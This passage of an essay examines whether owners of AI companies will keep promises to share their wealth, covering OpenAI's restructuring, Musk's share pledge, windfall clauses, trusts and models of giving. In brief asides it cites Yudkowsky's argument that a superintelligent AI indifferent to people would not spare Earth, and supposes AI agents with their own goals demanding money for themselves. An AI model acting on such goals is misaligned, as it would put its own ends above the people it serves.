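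In *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter of April 2025, former employees, law professors and AI researchers opposed an earlier version of the plan, which would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. They argued that OpenAI had created its unusual structure to put its mission ahead of profit, and that competitive pressure was exactly what the structure was supposed to withstand. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, to step in.

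After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Fortune (2026) reports that the Foundation can appoint every director of the company. The nonprofit kept its legal control, which outside officials had the power to defend, but gave up the profit cap. Its own board had to agree to that change, and most of the board's members were also directors of the company.

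OpenAI's founders may still have been sincere in 2019, just as Jefferson may have been sincere in his belief in emancipation. They could have found six years later that the promise conflicted with something they wanted more.

The Foundation has announced plans to spend $25 billion on health and on making AI safer, and has set no deadline. By December 2025 it had chosen 208 community nonprofits to share $40.5 million, and in 2026 it committed $1 billion, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips. That is under 1% of its stake. Its wealth is mostly in shares of OpenAI, which is not yet listed, so it may find it easier to give after the company goes public. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

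In April 2026 OpenAI also proposed a Public Wealth Fund, which would own a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people, including those who own no investments. Altman has talked to lawmakers of both parties about giving the public shares in AI companies. A fund set up by law could be more dependable than any pledge in the table, because people would have a right to the money. But OpenAI is suggesting what the government should do, and has not put any of its own shares into such a fund.

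### A share for every American child

Elon Musk's company SpaceX owns xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. The day after Anthropic announced its fund, Musk wrote on X, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public," and pledged one of his own SpaceX shares to every American child in 2027. eNCA puts the value of the gift at about $10.5 billion. The United States has roughly 73 million children, so each share would be worth about $145.

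The promise has some strengths. Musk has specified who will receive the shares, how many and in which year, so anyone can check at the end of 2027 whether he did what he said. The children would not have to prove to a charity that they deserved the shares, and once they owned them, Musk couldn't take them back. If he keeps the promise, he will give more in a year than the $8.4 billion that the Institute for Policy Studies credited him with giving in his life up to 2025.

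But $145 is too little to live on. Displaced workers without children would get nothing, and nor would anyone outside the United States get a share. Musk has not promised to repeat the gift, and he would have no legal duty to hand over the shares if he lost interest.

His earlier giving is a reason for doubt. The Musk Foundation gave away about $400 million in 2025, less than the year before, while its assets grew by more than $1 billion to about $16 billion, according to *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week* (Tronco, 2026). *马斯克捐了4亿美元，3.1亿进了自家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, cites Bloomberg in reporting that about $310 million of the $400 million went to another nonprofit that Musk founded, which plans to open a school and eventually a university. Much of the rest went to the Memphis area, where xAI has a data centre. Excluding the money for Musk's own nonprofit, the foundation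 gave away only about 0.6% of its assets.

The foundation had also given away less than the legal minimum of 5% for several years, and was still about $400 million short at the end of 2024. Musk and two associates are its only directors. The Economist's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026) notes that he has called philanthropy "bullshit" and that he led the dismantling of the American government's foreign aid agency.

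Musk sees his businesses, particularly those in electric cars and space travel, as his main contribution to humanity. He may be right that they have done more good than his foundation. An owner who thinks this way can sincerely want to benefit humanity and still feel no duty to support people his machines have replaced, because he believes he has already given them something better.

### Zuckerberg's changes of direction

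When their first daughter was born in 2015, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, during their lives. They give through the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Zuckerberg told investors that he intended to keep his majority of the votes at Facebook, now Meta.

They began with a wide range of causes, including science, schools, housing, immigration and criminal justice. In 2021 they handed most of their work on criminal justice and immigration to outside groups, along with $450 million to continue it. In 2025 they ended their support for the immigration group and closed their own diversity programmes, citing changes in the legal climate after Donald Trump returned to office. A free school that Chan had founded for poor children in East Palo Alto announced that it would close in 2026, as the couple's funding ended. In November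 2025 they made scientific research the main focus of their giving.

They had good reasons to concentrate on science. Chan is a doctor, and in 2016 the couple set a goal of helping to cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century. Many advisers tell donors to choose a few causes and stick to them, and a new treatment could help far more people than one school. These changes did not break their promise, because they had never said which causes the 99% would go to.

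Parents at the school still had to find places for their children elsewhere. An owner can keep a promise to humanity as a whole while abandoning the particular people relying on it. The timing of the couple's retreat from work on diversity and immigration also suggests that public and political approval had helped sustain it, though they may have lost faith in it for other reasons.

### Promising before the money arrives

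In 2020, *The Windfall Clause*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford, proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A company would owe nothing until its profits reached a set share of the world economy, and the rate would then rise in steps, like an income tax, as that share grew.

Suppose a clause took 20% of a company's annual profits above 1% of world output. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the company would owe nothing on its first $1.2 trillion of profit, which is far more than any company has ever earned in a year. If it made $3.2 trillion, it would owe a fifth of the remaining $2 trillion, or $400 billion.

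Signing early is cheap because a company may never have to pay. If it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of owing $400 billion, the expected cost is $4 billion, and less if the payment is decades away. In return, it might gain a better reputation and more trust from its staff and from governments. Companies might also all agree to share as a form of insurance, since none of them knows which will win.

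O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that a company might try to avoid paying, for instance by moving profits to a related firm that hadn't signed, and that a very powerful company might simply ignore the contract. OpenAI's cap points to another danger, which is that the terms can be changed by agreement. Like a windfall clause, the cap was promised early, when large profits were still a distant prospect, and OpenAI later persuaded the other parties to change it. A windfall clause would be safer if the intended recipients, or a court acting for them, had to approve any change. No leading AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause.

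### What would make a promise hold

A gift is more secure once the giver can't take it back, as with the 4.6 million shares Amodei has put in donor-advised funds. But those funds have no deadline for passing the money on, and he presumably still advises them on where it goes. An irrevocable gift to people who can spend it would be more secure still. It would also protect them if the founders died or sold their shares. Tenants in the Highlands often lost a sympathetic landlord's protection when he died or sold the estate.

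If the money is to last for decades, somebody has to look after it, usually trustees who don't work for the company. Anthropic has partly adopted this arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board, which oversees the company's fund. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees serve a purpose rather than particular people. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

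OpenAI's experience shows that trustees can lose even when the law is on their side. Its nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Fortune describes a paper's argument that these directors harmed the investors and the mission they were there to protect.

The staff could force Altman's return because OpenAI could not run without them. If AI did the work, staff would have no such power, which might make trustees stronger. But if the chief executive controlled the AI and refused to leave, the trustees might have nobody to carry out their orders.

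Promises are also more likely to be kept when particular people can demand what they are owed, as Lieutenant Roslovlev's serfs did in Russia. No displaced worker could sue Anthropic's founders for failing to give, or the OpenAI Foundation for spending its money on something else. Naming the beneficiaries would also stop an owner from meeting a promise to "humanity" by funding whatever interested her that year. Musk's pledge is the only one in the table that names its beneficiaries, although the children can't yet enforce it.

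Published accounts are the easiest safeguard to provide. The public knows where the Musk Foundation's money goes because American law makes foundations file tax returns, but neither Anthropic's fund nor the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative has to publish as much. Accounts let people see when an owner has broken a promise, though this does little good once the owner neither cares what they think nor fears what they might do.

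All of these safeguards depend to some extent on courts that are more powerful than the person making the promise. Even an irrevocable gift of shares gives the recipients only a legal claim on a company's profits. An owner who could ignore the courts could refuse to pay dividends on those shares, or issue so many new ones to herself that the old ones became worthless. The safest time to give up control is therefore before anyone has that much power, and the gift would need to include voting rights or other assets so that the recipients could defend it.

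The best promise would combine an irrevocable transfer with independent trustees and named people who could enforce it in court. None of the current promises has all three, though any of these owners could still add them. The restrictions on the Anthropic founders' shares will end by November 2027. After that, the founders will be free to put 80% of their stakes into an irrevocable trust, and each would still have billions of dollars.

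## Would a small share of the wealth be enough?

If AI made the world rich enough, a few owners who kept even modest promises to share could perhaps support everybody else, though most owners broke theirs.

Scott Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) makes this argument half in jest. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, addressed well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared joining a "permanent underclass" if they didn't get rich before AI took over. He thought AI would probably lead either to human extinction or to plenty for all, with only a narrow range of outcomes in between where oligarchs own everything. Even in that case, he wrote, Dario Amodei has pledged 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so the worst outcome is owning a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

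Astral Codex Ten later gave a more sober calculation. If the economy grows 100-fold, 1% of it will be as large as today's whole economy, and if it grows a million-fold, 0.0001% will be. Alexander estimates that Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so either share would be far less than they redistribute now.

Similar arithmetic applies to a small group of donors. The Forbes 400 have about $8 trillion, and 1% of that is $80 billion, or $10 for each person on Earth. If their wealth doubled 16 times, it would be about 65,000 times larger, and the same 1% would be about $650,000 each. Sixteen doublings would take 144 years at 8% growth a year, but only eight years if AI doubled their wealth every six months. A dollar would also have to buy as much food and housing as it does now, which is less certain for land than for anything machines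 can make.

### How much would each person get?

The argument can be written as a formula:

support per person = *W* × Σ(*s* × *g* × *r*) ÷ *N*

Here *W* is total wealth and *N* is the number of people. For each owner, *s* is the share of the wealth she owns, *g* is the fraction of that share she gives away, and *r* is the fraction of her gifts that reaches the people who need support. Σ means adding the results for all the owners.

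Suppose *W* is $50 quadrillion, roughly 100 times the world's wealth today, and *N* is 8 billion. An equal division would give everyone $6.25 million. Suppose instead that 1,000 equally rich people own everything, and half of what they give reaches people who need it. The table shows what each group of owners would provide, and what a single owner of the same type would provide if she owned everything.

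| Number of owners | Fraction each gives | Support per person from the group | Support per person from a single owner of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | nothing | $0 | $0 |
| 300 | 1% | $9,375 | $31,250 |
| 150 | 10% | $46,875 | $312,500 |
| 50 | 50% | $78,125 | $1,562,500 |

The 1,000 owners together would provide $134,375 per person. They would give 4.3% of their wealth on average, close to the share the Forbes 400 have given so far, and the 50 most generous would provide more than half of the total.

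Invested at 5%, $134,375 pays about $6,700 a year, which is a decent income in much of the world but poverty in the United States. The result also depends as much on *r* as on generosity. Very little of what billionaires give today reaches poor people as income, and if only 2% of these gifts did, each person would get a single payment of $5,375. If the world grew a million times richer instead of 100 times, the same payment would be about $54 million. So the optimistic argument is very strong for million-fold growth, but for 100-fold growth it depends on how much the owners give and how much of that reaches poor people.

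Now suppose one person, picked at random from the 1,000, owns everything. The expected support is still $134,375, but people would have to live on what that owner actually gives. There is a 50% chance that everyone gets nothing and an 80% chance that they get $31,250 or less. If ten owners choose independently, the chance that all of them give nothing is only one in 1,024.

Real owners would not choose independently, because they know one another and follow the same fashions. If the correlation between any two owners' giving is *c*, the variance of the average over *n* owners is *c* + (1 − *c*)/*n* times the variance for one owner. With a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the average over a thousand owners is still about half that for one owner.

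Someone who ends up with everything has probably tried hard to get it, so a single owner would not be a random pick either. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that superintelligence tends to concentrate power because whoever can spend the most on computing controls the best AI.

### Cruel owners and indifferent ones

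Extra wealth would let an owner act on her other urges as well as her kindness. If 1% of a vast fortune could keep everyone comfortable, the same amount could ruin a great many lives if she spent it on dominating people. Some people might live under a generous owner and others under a cruel one, with no way to move. In the experiments on power, ordinary participants took more from others once they had the chance.

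The best reason to think AI owners wouldn't mistreat people is that past masters usually did so for profit. Slaveholders wanted labour, and an owner with robots would not need to force anyone to work. People who want to feel superior can also do it by giving, as Opramoas did. But neither point applies to owners who enjoy cruelty, and a few of them would be enough to cause harm. Generous owners could feed the victims, but rescuing them would require a government or court strong enough to stop the cruel owners.

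One owner's kindness could give a ruthless owner a reason to hurt people he would otherwise have ignored. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes someone who threatens to mistreat animals to extort resources from a person who cares about them. An owner could threaten people in the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is unclear whether the parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or whether such a system would last.

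An owner can also leave people with nothing simply because she has other plans. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the argument that a superintelligent AI would leave Earth its sunlight because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He compares this to expecting $77 from Bernard Arnault, the luxury goods billionaire, because he has $170 billion. Arnault could easily spend $77, but being rich does not make him want to give it away.

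Yudkowsky was writing about AI systems with no concern for people, whereas most human owners presumably have some. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why a little concern might go a long way. People's wants for themselves tend to fill up, while the wish to help others fills up more slowly, so a rich enough person will spend more and more on others. A simple model shows how this works. Suppose an owner divides her money so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

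*u* = √*x* + *kg*

This time *g* is the number of dollars she gives to others, *x* is what she spends on herself, and *k* measures how much she cares about them. She spends on herself until one more dollar would bring her less than *k*, which happens when *x* = 1/(4*k*²). If *k* is 0.00001, she stops at $2.5 billion and gives away the rest. With $10 billion she would give 75%, and with $1 trillion she would give 99.75%.

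But some selfish wants may never be satisfied. She might want ever more galaxies for her collection, more copies of herself, or monuments larger than her rival's. If each dollar spent this way gives her even slightly more than the *k* she gets from giving, she will give nothing, however rich she becomes. The optimistic argument therefore depends on what she does once she has everything she needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that today's billionaires, who already have everything they need, give about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. They expect richer people to spend a larger share of their money on others, but see no strong reason to expect them to spend most of it that way.

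### Generosity over time

An owner's heirs may not share her values. If each generation has a 90% chance of continuing the payments, the chance that they last through seven generations is below half. AI might let owners themselves live far longer. In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that people who expect to live for millennia have selfish reasons to care how the distant future goes. Those reasons would lead them to look after their own future, but not necessarily anyone else's.

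A single large gift of capital would deal with this problem better than a long life, as long as the recipients kept it. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but many people sold them cheaply, and a small group ended up controlling much of the country's industry. A share that pays an income but cannot be sold would be safer.

A one-time gift also eases the worry that generous owners will lose out to selfish ones. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and both earn a 20% return each year. If one gives away 1% of her wealth once, she stays 1% behind the other. If she instead gives away 1% every year, she has 37% as much as the other after a century. If she gives away 10% every year, she has less than 1% as much within 50 years.

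MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that competition could also favour altruists. Someone who wants to help people in the future has a reason to save, while a selfish rival may spend his money on himself, so altruists could end up owning more. But a selfish person who is patient can save just as much, and the most important decisions may come too early for the altruists to catch up.

### Would AI make its owners kinder?

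An owner with a superintelligent adviser could reflect on her values far more deeply than anyone can now. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would probably work out what was right and do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree, and most of their reasons also apply to whether an owner would come to care about people without work.

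One reason is that people now face penalties for holding unusual moral views. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Pressure can therefore create values that people later hold sincerely. This is hopeful for the first AI owners, who grew up under many such pressures, but less so for descendants who never feel them.

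Much past moral progress also came from people protesting and striking on their own behalf. People replaced by AI could still protest, but striking would give them no leverage.

Advice would help only an owner who wanted to follow it. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and owners could choose their AIs in the same way. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, you might buy your partner a birthday present even though you suspect that years of moral reflection would persuade you to spend the money on someone needier. If moral beliefs motivate people to act, an owner who likes her life has a reason to avoid learning that she should give most of her money away, and if they don't, she could learn it and still keep her money.

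Goldstein and Salib reply that people who isolate themselves to protect their moral beliefs can't spread them, and that those who go out to preach risk being persuaded. If open debate favours the truth, better values should win in the end. This is a reasonable account of a free society, but an owner whose machines supplied everything she wanted would lose little by avoiding debate.

However, MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking whether people would agree closely enough to create something near the best possible future, and they think small differences in values could prevent it. Feeding and housing everyone requires much less agreement. People with very different ideals make ending hunger and disease a high priority, and owners who cared about these goals could pay indifferent owners not to block them.

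Even if a small share of the wealth would be enough, at least one owner has to be willing to pay to support strangers. If one person in ten is willing, there is a 35% chance that none of ten randomly chosen owners would be. With 100 owners, the chance that none would be is about one in 38,000.

### Comfortable people without a vote

Even if generous payments arrive, the recipients could still be living under rulers they can't remove. Astral Codex Ten accepts that coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny number of people are serious concerns, but says they have more to do with freedom and democracy than with poverty. It also warns that people who lose their jobs early may have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough to make support cheap.

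Freedom and income are hard to separate, though, because people without power can't make anyone continue the payments. Even their savings are safe only while someone enforces their property rights. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that people who expect their shares in AI companies to buy them galaxies lack imagination about how much else would change. A commenter's reply agrees that property rights might not survive, but defends considering their survival as one of many possibilities.

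Goldstein and Salib's best answer is to keep democracy. They use a political science theory that leaders spend money to please the people who keep them in power. A ruler with $1 billion who needs 100 supporters can give them $10 million each. A leader with the same money who needs 50 million voters could give them only $20 each, and would win more support by building hospitals that everyone can use. A small group of AI owners who ruled together would be like the first ruler, with no political reason to spend anything on the public.

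Goldstein and Salib also consider the worry that owners will stop sharing once nobody can revolt. They reply that cheap new weapons might make ordinary citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that AI agents with their own goals might demand redistribution too. Both are possible, but it would be alarming to live under a welfare system that depends on citizens having terrible weapons, and poor AI agents might want the money for themselves.

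### Owners who would vote for a tax but not give

So far each owner has decided alone. A moral public good is an outcome, such as the end of poverty, that many people value for moral reasons no matter who pays for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, explains how people who refuse to pay for such a good alone may all gladly agree to pay for it together.

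Suppose there are 1,000 equally rich owners who each care a little about the poor. Each owner values a dollar that reaches a poor person at one cent, whoever sent it.

| What happens | Cost to her | Poor people receive | Worth to her | Net result for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gives $1 alone | $1 | $1 | $0.01 | loses $0.99 |
| All 1,000 owners pay $1 | $1 | $1,000 | $10 | gains $9 |
| The other 999 pay and she doesn't | $0 | $999 | $9.99 | gains $9.99 |

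She won't give alone, but she would vote for a tax on all the owners, including herself. She would like it even better if only the others paid. Every other owner is in the same position, so nobody pays if payment is voluntary. Participants in the Becker Friedman Institute's experiment behaved in much the same way.

Agreements among owners therefore matter as much as their kindness. Even if every owner in the example cared twice as much, an owner who gave a dollar on her own would get only two cents' worth of satisfaction from it, so she would keep her money. An enforceable agreement to give would change the outcome even if the owners' values stayed the same.

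Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which total wealth is $100 trillion. People in the model care about their own basic needs, about selfish projects that can always absorb more money, and very slightly about a good that everyone values. A single person who owns all the wealth spends nothing on the shared good. Ten billion people who own equal shares but act separately also spend nothing on it. If they can make a binding agreement to contribute, they spend $99 trillion on it.

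Davidson and colleagues doubt that a voluntary contract would be enough. If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, one person can block it by refusing. If it needs only 90%, each person can hope that enough others will sign without her. With 1,000 people who value the shared good at one cent per dollar, as in the example, they calculate that such a contract would succeed only about a third of the time. Someone might also alter her own mind so that she no longer cared about the poor, and then nobody would expect her to pay. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a government with the power to tax is still the best arrangement.

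These problems might be less severe for a small group of AI owners. Ten people can negotiate until they all sign. Davidson and colleagues think social pressure works best in communities of up to a few thousand people, so it is a poor way to organise billions of people but might be enough for the owners. But a smaller group gains less from an agreement. With ten owners, each dollar an owner paid would bring only $10 in total, and she would agree only if she valued a dollar for the poor at more than ten cents.

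The argument also depends on people's preferences. Davidson and colleagues note that many people seem to spend a fixed fraction of their money on good causes, however much good it does. An agreement that made each dollar do more good would not lead them to give more. If no agreement is possible, concentrating wealth can sometimes leave more for others. The owner who kept $2.5 billion for herself would leave almost all of a $10 trillion fortune for others if she owned it alone, but 1,000 owners like her with $10 billion each would keep $2.5 trillion in total.

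When owners pay different amounts, an owner who cares only about these costs and benefits should support the tax if the value she puts on a dollar for the recipients, as a fraction of a dollar of her own, is greater than her share of the total bill. Sergey Brin, for example, might have owed 13% of California's billionaire tax, based on the union's estimate of what it would raise. He would have gained from it only if he valued a dollar spent on Californians' health care and the tax's other causes at more than 13 cents of his own money. For a billionaire who owed an average amount, half a cent would have been enough. The richest owners therefore have to care the most before they will support such a tax, and someone who owned everything would have to value a dollar for the recipients more than a dollar of her own, because she would pay the whole bill.
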